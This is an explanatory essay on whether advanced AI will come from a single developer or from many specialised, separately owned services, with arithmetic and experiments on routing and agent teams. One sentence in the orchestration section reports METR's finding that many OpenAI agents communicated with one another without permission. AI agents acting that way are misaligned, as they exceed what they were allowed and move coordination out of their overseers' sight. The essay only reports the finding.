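# Advanced AI from many suppliers: effects on firms, countries, cities and the spread of technology

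## What it means for advanced AI to come from many suppliers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program. Discussions of its future have mostly pictured a single-developer path, in which one company trains and owns a very capable system that it can apply to almost any kind of intellectual work. On the ecosystem path, the capability comes from many specialised services that different organisations build, own and sell to one another, much as a car maker buys tyres, glass and brakes from other firms.

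Which path the world takes, or what mixture of the two, affects who earns money from AI, how soon a new ability reaches rival developers, and which countries and cities prosper. Several terms in this debate have loose everyday meanings, so they need precise definitions first.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns an input into an output. For example, it might take a photograph and output the word "dachshund". Most people use a model only as part of an AI system, in which a developer has joined it to other components, such as a chat window and a filter that blocks certain replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), makes the same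 distinction, calling models essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The distinction matters commercially because the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that sells the system built on it.

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or another system. For example, when a traveller points a phone at a Portuguese menu, one service reads the text and another translates it, and the traveller sees only the English. Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that services such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, along with many others hidden inside other services, already dominated the practical use of AI.

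An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal it was given. An agent asked to book the cheapest train that reaches Vienna before noon searches timetables, compares fares, fills in the booking form and pays. The line between agents and simpler services is blurry. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler admitted that nobody had a sharp definition, but he was inclined to use the word for any system that is best thought of as pursuing goals, planning, and interacting with the world. A self-driving car fits this description, but a translation program doesn't, however much history and chemistry it has learned, because it only turns one text into another. An agent can itself be a service, as when a firm sells the use of the train-booking agent by the trip.

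An orchestrator splits a job into tasks, assigns them to services and combines the results, as a general contractor does with plumbers and electricians. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A assembles the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

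Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. AI data centres hold very large numbers of chips related to the graphics chip in a games console. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A machine that performed a billion billion of these steps every second would take about 116 days to complete 10²⁵ of them.

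Training stores what a model learns in a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Many developers keep these numbers on their own computers and charge for access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. It could also modify the model, and the original developer cannot take back the downloaded weights.

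Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task people routinely do, such as preparing a tax return, drafting a lease or planning a chemistry lesson. Definitions differ slightly in how much they require. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", whereas the Singapore Consensus requires only most cognitive work. Definitions also usually assume that AGI is a single model or system, and this matters more for the ecosystem path. A large enough collection of services might together pass every test of generality, even if no single service could.

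### A short history of the idea

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed running large computer systems as markets in which software modules with different owners would charge one another for processor time, storage and services. Drexler's 2019 report described advanced AI in a similar way, as "comprehensive AI services", an expanding set of bounded services, including services that develop new ones, which would in time cover the whole range of human tasks. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, connected the two works.

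In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues took up the theme, crediting Drexler, and named one possible outcome "patchwork AGI". In this outcome, general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

### Parts and owners

All of these proposals involve many parts, but they differ on who owns them. Readers can easily miss this difference because "many services" sounds like "many suppliers". It helps to count parts and owners separately. An engineer can change the number of parts in an afternoon by splitting one agent into ten, while the number of owners changes more slowly, as firms enter the market, buy one another or fail.

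| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **One part** | A developer trains a single model and sells access to it through its own chat app | Several universities pool money and chips to train one model, which they govern jointly |
| **Many parts** | A company runs thousands of its own agents under its own orchestrator | One firm's booking agent hires a translation service and a payment service from two other firms |

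Only the bottom right-hand cell is an ecosystem. The company with thousands of agents may have a complex division of labour, but it has one owner, so it belongs to the single-developer path if it also built the underlying models. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes arrangements like this as the dominant form of multi-agent AI through 2025. Human developers assigned each agent a role (researcher, writer, coder), gave it tools and set the order of tasks, all within one organisation under central control. Such an organisation can reassign or switch off any of its agents without negotiating. Where the booking agent, the translator and the payment service have separate owners, those owners have to negotiate such changes, and any of them can refuse, raise its price or work for a competitor.

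Miller and Drexler had separate owners in mind from the start, but Drexler's 2019 report leaves the question of ownership open. It treats the structure of the tasks and the centralisation of the organisations as "distinct considerations, and only loosely coupled", so one dominant laboratory could in principle build the entire range of services. Tomašev and colleagues describe a decentralised economy of agents, but note that the agents may be copies of a single base model, in which case one supplier could be responsible for many of them. Evidence that many narrow systems can together do general work would therefore not, by itself, be a reason to expect many firms to supply it.

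Internal prices do not show that a system has more than one owner either. In the 1988 scheme, the owners of machines charge the modules that run on them, the modules pass those costs on and may add a royalty, and the final user pays for everything. But Miller and Drexler point out that if the user also owns the machines and the modules, the currency only circulates inside the system. It may still help to assign work to the right machine, but no independent supplier earns anything from it.

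Miller and Drexler expected small modules in a true ecosystem to cluster into "firms" with simple internal rules, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", rather than trade separately at every step. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. Buying and selling has its own costs, such as advertising, negotiation, accounting and establishing trust, and for small enough transactions these costs exceed any benefit. The realistic question about AI is therefore how large these clusters become.

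### Between the two paths in late 2026

At the end of 2026 the world has elements of both paths. A few leading developers, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable models. Open-weight models trail them by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, according to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026). Many more firms train no frontier models and build products on other developers' models, either renting access or downloading the weights.

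The number of suppliers depends on whether one counts agents or the models they run on. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty prominent agents, found that nearly all of them relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also found that, apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Customers can therefore choose among many agents, but most of those agents get their core ability from the same three companies.

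The sample probably makes the dependence look somewhat greater than it is across the whole economy. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the index, one criterion for inclusion was a developer valued at more than a billion dollars, and the data stop at the end of 2025. A small firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines would not appear. Much is also happening outside the big products. The Singapore Consensus reports that in early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, though we can't tell from an agent's open code who owns the model it calls on.

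A practical way to judge such cases is to ask what would happen if the model's supplier doubled its price or withdrew the model. If the agent's builder could switch to another model with little loss, supply is fairly dispersed, even though every agent runs on a model rented from another company. If the product would fail without that model, its builder is closer to a retailer of one developer's system.

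### Two meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion" also has two meanings. One is the spread of a capability from the developer that had it first to other developers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the Singapore Consensus reports that scientists broadly expect abilities at this level to proliferate, in some cases through open models. The imitation lag is the time between a capability first appearing at one developer and others matching it.

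Economists more often use "diffusion" to mean that a technology comes into productive use across an economy, and they call the delay in this process the adoption lag. Electricity and information technology are the standard examples. Tomašev and colleagues cite them to illustrate the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising work and on supporting equipment, measured productivity dips, and the large gains arrive later.

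The two lags have different causes. A developer that wants to match a rival needs compute, data and know-how, or it can take a shortcut through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A business that wants to use agents has to reorganize jobs, connect old databases and decide how far to trust the results. The Singapore Consensus names worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adopting agents. An open-weight model might therefore match the leading models within months while hospitals take years to change how they keep records. Conversely, a country with no AI developer of its own can adopt imported systems quickly.

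AI use is uneven across countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) stated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures count all users equally, whether they ask a chatbot for a soup recipe or rebuild a factory's ordering around AI agents. They are therefore a poor guide to productive use, which I expect they overstate.

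### The questions that follow

Can specialised services together provide general capability, and on which kinds of work does a combination of systems beat one general model? Even if combinations do well, a single firm might own all the parts, so it also matters what pushes supply toward few owners or many. Separate owners need ways to find, trust and pay one another, such as protocols, marketplaces and routers (components that choose which model or service handles a request). Another question is which firms keep the profit.

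The two kinds of diffusion raise the questions of how long rivals take to catch up with a leader and which countries, cities and regions gain as AI enters ordinary work. Automated AI research could change the answers to all of these questions. Drexler himself acknowledged in 2019 that steeply accelerating progress from one group's private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and in effect concentrate the strongest capabilities in a single leader.

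## How specialised services could add up to general capability

Narrow services can add up to general capability only if together they cover enough tasks and each task reaches a service able to do it. Three accounts describe how this could happen: Drexler's comprehensive AI services, the patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues, and the sociological account in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). All three give fairly good reasons to think that advanced AI will have many parts, but much less reason to think that those parts will have many owners.

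### Covering a space of tasks

Drexler pictures every task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Translating a lease from Portuguese lies near translating one from Spanish and far from steering a lorry. Each service covers a region of the space, as a tile covers part of a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no existing service can do.

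This picture could also serve as an engineering method. Machine-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and give similar things similar lists. A developer could do the same for tasks and services. The vector for a task might encode the kind of work (vision, say), the subject (a city street), the output (a map of distances) and how fast the answer must come. To find a suitable service, the system would compare the task's vector q with each service's vector k, for example by their cosine similarity:

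cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the vectors. A task at (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a service at (4, 3) and 0 against a service at (4, −3), so the system would choose the first. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, and almost any two random vectors of that size score close to 0, so a high score is unlikely to arise by chance. Drexler cited a search algorithm that found the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba was already using it to recommend products.

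### Services that build other services

A fixed set of services would always leave gaps, so the mechanism also needs a way to make new ones. Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, step by step. The AI research that people still do consists of human tasks, so AI will come to automate that too, including the work of building new services. The first premise, that AI can eventually do everything people do, is a large assumption. Drexler adds that AI research is no exception and that no single system has to do all of it. Designing a chip, writing a benchmark (a standard test) and searching for a better network design are separate jobs, and none of them requires competence at everything.

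Suppose a farmer wants a service that recognises olive-tree diseases in photographs, and none exists. One service asks the farmer which diseases matter and what camera she uses. Another finds the closest existing network, perhaps one that recognises vine diseases. Others collect olive photographs, retrain the network on them and test it. If no existing network is close enough, the request goes to a slower and more expensive set of services that try new designs and training methods. The first farmer has to wait for this work, but the next olive farmer gets an answer at once.

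Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The system as a whole meets that definition, though no single component does. He calls its coverage "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that it keeps approaching the full range of tasks but may never reach it.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence also consists mainly of brittle expertise in particular fields, so anyone who denies that an "archipelago" of artificial experts is intelligent would have to exclude most human achievement by the same standard. This seems right about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't settle whether the artificial experts can work together on a job that needs several of them.

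The mechanism does not require the services to have different owners. One of Drexler's examples is a division of labour within a single translation system. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them roles.

### Learning a skill and exercising it

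We use the word "intelligent" both for a child who learns quickly and for an expert who performs well. Drexler thinks that discussions of AI confuse these two abilities because they are so closely linked in people. Yet a brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems with what she already knew. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance. They train a model, freeze it and release it, and the released version can translate leases all year without changing.

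Since learning can happen away from the work, it can draw on the experience of many machines at once. If N self-driving cars send their recordings to one development centre, the centre gathers the same experience in 1/N of the time a single car would take, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, supplies more than eleven years of non-stop driving every day.

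Centralised learning favours fewer owners, because a company with a tenth of the cars gathers experience at a tenth of the speed unless it can pool data with its rivals. Yet Drexler also relies on competition. He wants clients to be able to compare several proposals and use one system to find faults in another's work, and he notes that such checks depend on independent competitors and reviewers. One company could train a varied set of reviewers, but it would still have its own reasons to prefer a favourable review. Drexler's report does not explain why many independent suppliers would stay in business if learning were centralised.

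### Why self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness

In an older picture of AI progress, a single agent repeatedly rewrites its own program and gets better at rewriting it each time. Drexler saw little practical reason to build such an agent. It would have to be good at AI development before it could do anything else remarkable, and its builders could use that same ability openly, as a set of development services.

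A shipping company that wants better routes could buy an agent that redesigns itself, or it could buy a route planner and receive a new version every month. The planner doesn't need to be able to do the research that improves it, and engineers can test each version knowing that it will not change after release. The self-modifying agent would plan the routes no better, and its behaviour would be harder for the company to predict.

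Drexler expected comprehensive services to make such agents easier to build, and thought someone probably would build them unless others actively prevented it. His case against their usefulness rested partly on the engineering claim that combining very different abilities in one system adds complexity and brings little benefit.

### What large language models changed

A large language model learns to predict text from a large and varied body of writing, and can then do many kinds of work for which its developers never built a separate system. When Drexler revisited his report after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, whereas one general model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this considerably weakened his argument from complexity, but did not think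 it settled the matter. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them.

Drexler kept most of the rest of his earlier view. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs, through written instructions and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the job), and the adapted models are often cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. On his revised view, generality makes specialisation easier, as a broad education makes it easier to train someone as a tax adviser. Language models also gave him a clearer example of learning without acting, since they learn a great deal about the world from text alone. By June 2025 he was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model might interpret a customer's request and hand the detailed work to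 other models.

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with having seen, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first appear as many interacting services. Drexler was right about the services, but the change from separately trained networks to one model playing many roles matters a good deal for ownership. A small firm can hope to train the best network in its niche if each service needs its own, but if one model serves as translator, summariser and programmer, the firm will more often adapt a model that somebody else trained.

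*Position* (2026) and *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both argue from the No Free Lunch theorem that general capability requires many agents with different strengths. According to the theorem, no learning method outperforms the others when averaged over all possible problems. But a system that routes tasks among fifty specialists is also a method, so the theorem gives it no advantage over a single model. Any advantage must come from the structure of the tasks people care about, which *Position* also stresses, and only experiments can show how large it is.

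### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues begin with the fact that individual agents have uneven abilities. A model may solve doctoral-level problems and then fail at an easy one. The software that developers build around a model adds to the differences between agents. An agent with a legal database and a fixed procedure for reviewing contracts will do well on contracts, but perhaps less well on other tasks. These differences make the agents' strengths complementary, and a patchwork AGI would depend on agents complementing each other.

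An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to an agent that is better at it, split the task into easier pieces, work on it jointly with others or, in a market, buy the missing skill. Dividing the work also eases the limits of a single model. If an archive is too long for one model to take in at once, for example, ten agents can each read a tenth of it.

The financial report from the previous section shows what the agents pass to one another. Suppose a client asks how a furniture maker is doing.

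- Agent A, the orchestrator, breaks up the request and asks Agent B for recent news and company filings.
- Agent B searches, and returns two years of accounts and an article about rising timber prices.
- Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts four numbers from the accounts. Revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million, and net income fell from $20 million to $18.4 million.
- Agent D writes and runs code on these numbers. Sales grew by 15%, but profit on each dollar of sales fell from 10 cents to 8.
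- Agent A links the thinner margin to the price of timber and writes the summary.

In Tomašev and colleagues' example, Agent A needs the other agents mostly for their tools. If it could search, read filings and run code itself, it might well write the report alone. The example clearly illustrates how a patchwork would work, but it is weak evidence that anyone would need one. It also doesn't show that the agents would have different owners, since the client would get the same report whether they belonged to four firms or to one bank.

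The hypothesis depends partly on timing, because a single model that became good at everything first would make the patchwork unnecessary for generality. Individual systems have improved quickly since December 2025. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list things that people had already done with frontier AI, at high cost, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also regard large collectives of agents as one of four routes by which AI could go beyond human level, alongside bigger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves AI. They expect that the routes may run in parallel. Collectives could therefore still matter a great deal even if a single model becomes general first.

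### With or without an orchestrator

General capability might build up gradually as agents acquire skills. It might also arrive suddenly, without any change in the agents, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing jobs and choosing agents.

Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen even without a central orchestrator. An agent might find another in a directory and pay it for help. That agent might do the same, and the resulting chain of requests could complete a job that nobody had planned as a whole. Agents with a single owner can organise themselves too. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another without permission.

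People might also be part of the patchwork. An agent network could hire an electrician to inspect a fuse box while setting the goals and coordinating everything else itself. Tomašev and colleagues would count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, because the human contribution is narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may act as a unit, like a company, or trade as people do in a financial market, where prices combine the knowledge of participants who share no common goal. The market version is closest to a prediction that AI will have many owners, because its participants act on their own incentives. But the hypothesis allows for both, and they don't estimate how much each would contribute.

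### Cheap specialists and the cost of connecting them

The main economic argument for a patchwork is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs. A business sorting its post rarely needs a model capable of research mathematics, so it chooses a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support a large number of specialised agents and the routers that direct work to them.

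Whether a specialist is worth using also depends on the cost of connecting it. Suppose an insurer sorts 10,000 letters a month. A general model charges 5 cents a letter and an equally accurate specialist charges 1 cent, so the specialist saves $400 a month. If connecting the specialist to the insurer's systems costs $9,600, the insurer recovers that money in two years. If a common standard cuts the cost to $400, the insurer recovers it in one month. The same reasoning applies across an economy, which is why Tomašev and colleagues predict that lower integration costs will make the network of agents denser, and therefore more capable as a whole. They think adoption could speed up sharply if the costs fell almost to zero. If the costs stay high, the network will remain sparse and general capability will emerge later, if at all.

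Falling prices can reduce the savings from using a specialist. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. If both of the insurer's prices fell tenfold, the specialist would save only $40 a month, and even the cheap connection would take ten months to pay for itself. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper than frontier models, but a slight saving covers the cost of a new connection only when there is a lot of work.

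Cheap specialists also need not come from separate firms, because a leading developer can sell small models beside its large one. Two other arguments bear more directly on who would own the services. Genewein and colleagues think it highly likely that cognitive work that today's AI can do will become a standard commodity with interchangeable suppliers, except where a task strictly requires a frontier model. Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to dispersed knowledge. A freight firm in Porto may know which documents its local customs office tends to query, while a distant developer doesn't. The firm could sell that knowledge, although it could do so through an agent that runs on the developer's model.

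### How anyone would know

A developer can give a single model a set of tests and announce the result. A patchwork might have no comparable day of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose to look for a collective signature. The network would routinely solve tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest that observers track three things:

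- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters form within the network, exchanging large amounts of information and acting as lasting "intelligence cores"

In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi also warned that tests of individual agents would miss abilities that arise from their interaction. The difficult part of the proposal is comparing the group with an agent working alone. In the furniture example, the result depends on whether the testers let Agent A use a search engine. A fair test would give the best single agent every tool available to the group. Otherwise the group might do better only because it had better tools, and observers might wrongly conclude that they had found a patchwork AGI.

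None of these signs would show who owned the network. Nie and colleagues designed one such system, Holos, to hold millions of agents, and they present it as a possible route to AGI. Its software creates an agent's profile by combining a role, a qualifier and a task (such as "Senior Analyst", "Privacy-focused" and "Financial Report Visualization"). The profile stays in a database, using almost no resources, until it is needed for a job. The platform then gives the agent a language model and tools, and an orchestrator assigns work through a kind of market. Outside agents can connect, but the platform generates its own population from a single template. A map of the traffic among a million such agents might look like a busy economy, even if one organisation ran nearly all of them.

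### Intelligence as a society

Evans and colleagues argue from history that the picture of one giant artificial mind is almost certainly wrong. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, as new ways for minds to work together rather than improvements in individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system could coordinate more than any scribe could. They expect AI to continue this sequence, with billions of people interacting with far more AI agents.

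But their experimental evidence comes from inside single models. Two openly released reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that these steps often read like a conversation in which different voices propose, question and check ideas, which they call a "society of thought". When they prompted and strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved, so they conclude that the debate causes part of the models' advantage. They also report that training which rewards a model only for correct answers makes such debates more common. These findings are evidence about how reasoning works within one model from one developer. They may even weaken the case for many suppliers, since a customer who can get a useful debate from one model has less need to pay for a second one.

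They also describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and merge the results. A copy can make further copies when it meets a problem of its own. All these agents usually still have one owner.

Evans and colleagues' claims about separate actors concern institutions. They want agents to have roles and rules like those of a courtroom, which works because people understand the roles of judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. These arrangements require separate control, because an audit means little if the company being audited runs the auditor. But this is an argument about how people should organise AI, not a prediction that markets will organise it that way.

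The historical analogy also gives weaker support for many owners than for many parts. People had to cooperate as separate individuals because nobody could copy an expert or merge two brains. Gharbawi's other comparisons include ant colonies and the neurons of a brain, but in both the parts serve a single whole. Of his examples, only human societies have parts that own property and can refuse to work. A company that runs a million copies of its own model faces no such refusals.

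## When a combination of systems beats one general model

A combination of systems can perform worse than a single model, even when each part is good at its job, because dividing work introduces mistakes. An orchestrator may send a task to the wrong specialist, and agents leave things out when they summarise their work for one another. A combination performs better only if the gains from specialisation outweigh these mistakes.

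### The objections of 2019

Soon after Drexler published his report, Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Peter McCluskey each doubted that separate services could keep up with a unified system. Shah argued from the history of deep learning, in which engineers first built vision and translation systems from hand-designed stages, then got better results by training one network to learn the whole path from input to output (end-to-end training). He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less compute, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

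Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that many complex tasks don't split cleanly. To write the essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He also pointed out that people reuse most of the same mental faculties from task to task. If many services needed similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to unify them. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Ngo without naming him, directly after quoting Shah, so readers can easily attribute Ngo's objections to Shah.

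Ngo objected only to modules whose roles and connections people must specify, or at least understand, because networks learn better connections than people can design. A firm that sells a service has to describe it well enough for a customer to test it and write a contract for it. Ngo's objection is therefore a stronger argument against dividing a system among several owners than against building it from modules.

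McCluskey was more sympathetic to Drexler. He noted that modularity usually makes software easier to develop but seems less important in machine learning. He also worried that if people divide the search for a cancer cure into narrow jobs and check each one, the cure may come hours or even months later than it would from an agent that did everything itself.

Drexler replied that broad ability consists of many different tasks, each with its own path from input to output, so there is no single path to train end to end. Organic chemistry and ancient Greek, for example, have little relevance to each other. He added that an integrated agent needs some mechanism for combining its skills, and that the same mechanism could presumably combine services. Hanson thought the critics were assuming that work comes in large natural "lumps" that would be much less efficient if broken up. Firms tend to keep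 work in-house when it needs tight coordination, and to buy much of the rest from outside. He expected very large AI systems to need a lot of internal structure, as large software systems do.

Shah later restated his claim to allow for both designs. For any task, a single trained system does better above some threshold of data, model size and compute, and that threshold is higher for harder tasks. As resources grow, single systems take over work that combinations used to do, while people use combinations for still harder work. The history of language models fits this fairly well. The claim also implies that experiments go out of date quickly, because each one finds the threshold only for the models it used.

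### What a router has to get right

Suppose a business receives equal numbers of legal and medical questions. A general model answers 80% of both correctly. Two specialists each answer 90% correctly in their own field and 50% in the other. If the router picks the right specialist with probability p, the pair's score is

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

This exceeds 0.8 only if p is above 0.75, so a router that chooses correctly 70% of the time makes the business worse off than it was with the general model. More generally, the router's accuracy must satisfy

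p > (g − w) / (s − w)

where g is the general model's score, s is the right specialist's and w is the wrong specialist's. If the general model improves to 88%, the router has to be right more than 95% of the time. If the wrong specialist still manages 70%, anything better than a coin toss will do.

Routing is easier when the router can also choose the general model. Suppose the router picks the right specialist 95% of the time on half the questions and sends the rest to the general model. Accuracy is 88% on the first half and 80% on the second, for an average of 84%. This is better than using the general model alone or routing only among specialists.

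Combining models that are truly specialised can bring large gains. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open-weight models from 2024, one general and two specialised, on broad knowledge, predicting what short programs do, and competition mathematics.

| Model | Knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Qwen2-7B) | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
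| Code specialist (DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite) | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| Mathematics specialist (Qwen2-Math-7B) | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% |

The code specialist has the highest average of any single model across the three tests, at 54.7%, while a perfect router would average 61.7%. By the same arithmetic as before, a router that spread its mistakes evenly would need to choose correctly only about half the time to beat the code specialist, and a random choice among the three models is right a third of the time. These results favour routing among models from two developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the three kinds of question are unusually easy to tell apart. A much larger general model could beat all three, so the scores only show what specialisation adds among small models.

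A single agent that does all the work still has to do some routing. Developers can give it a library of skills, each with instructions for one kind of job, and let it choose among them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that such an agent could perform nearly as well as a team while using far fewer tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Once the library passed a certain size, though, the agent became much worse at choosing. The main cause was similarity among the skills, more than their number. Sorting the skills into groups and having the agent pick a group first helped. An orchestrator would probably have the same trouble choosing among forty nearly identical contract-review services in a marketplace.

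### Chains, checks and handovers

Many jobs take a series of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The calculation is the same whether one model does every step or 20 agents do one each. Splitting the chain helps only if it makes the steps more reliable or errors easier to catch.

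Suppose a checker reviews each step and orders one new attempt when it finds a mistake. If it catches a share c of the mistakes, and the new attempt is as reliable as the first, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × c × 0.98. Agents may also lose information whenever they pass work on. The table shows how much checking and these losses matter.

| Arrangement of 20 steps | Chance that all succeed |
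|---|---|
| No checks | 67% |
| Checker catches half the mistakes | 81% |
| Checker catches 90% of the mistakes | 95% |
| No checks, and each of 19 handovers fails 1% of the time | 55% |

A good checker is therefore worth more than a modest improvement in the workers. The calculation assumes that the checker can detect mistakes the worker missed. If both are copies of one model with the same gap in its knowledge, the checker may approve the mistakes that gap causes. Checking against a compiler, a proof checker or a bank balance avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the model knows.

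*WybeCoder* (2026) gives an idea of how far a team of agents can grow when software can verify its work. The system writes programs along with proofs that they meet their specifications, and its agents divide a proof into smaller goals. After a certain number of model calls, extra compute is better used to start a fresh copy of the system than to continue the current one. With GPT-5, that number was about 22 for an agent working in sequence and about 1,200 for the team.

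### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Comparisons of teams with single agents often give the team more compute, so it is hard to know what caused any improvement. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept prompts and tools the same across designs, and gave single agents more rounds of reasoning to make up for a team's parallel work.

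The study tested four kinds of agent team. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed it. Decentralised teams debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but their agents also had some direct discussion.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Design of best team |
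|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

The table makes the teams look better than they generally were, because it shows the best of four designs, picked after the results were known. Across all designs and tasks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, and individual results ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain. Small differences on the command-line and bug-fixing tasks mean little, because each set-up attempted only 20 problems.

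Records of the agents' work explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. None had to wait for the others, and together they examined more than a single agent following one lead at a time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the item. Teams split these steps into separate jobs, with one agent researching a recipe that was available instantly and another checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and used their budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

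Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, probably because a capable agent leaves the team less to improve while the overhead of coordination remains. But 45% is best treated as a rule of thumb. Office tasks are an exception, and the statistical evidence weakens when the analysis accounts for the relationship between results on the same benchmark. The full statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design for 87% of new combinations of AI model and task within the same benchmarks.

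Checking clearly improved the teams' results. Averaged over the six tasks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams and 47.7% for decentralised ones. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time. The orchestrator's review was especially good at catching omissions, where an agent failed to use something that had already come up.

The teams that checked their work did about as well as the single agents, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams and five times as many as hybrid ones. The paper describes the budgets for reasoning tokens as matched, which is hard to reconcile with gaps this large, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact ratios.

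One group of researchers controlled all the agents in these experiments. No agent had to negotiate a price, hide its methods from a competitor or decide whether to trust a stranger. Teams of separately owned agents would also have to do these things, so the results probably overstate how well such teams would do against a single agent.

### Blending models or repeating the best one

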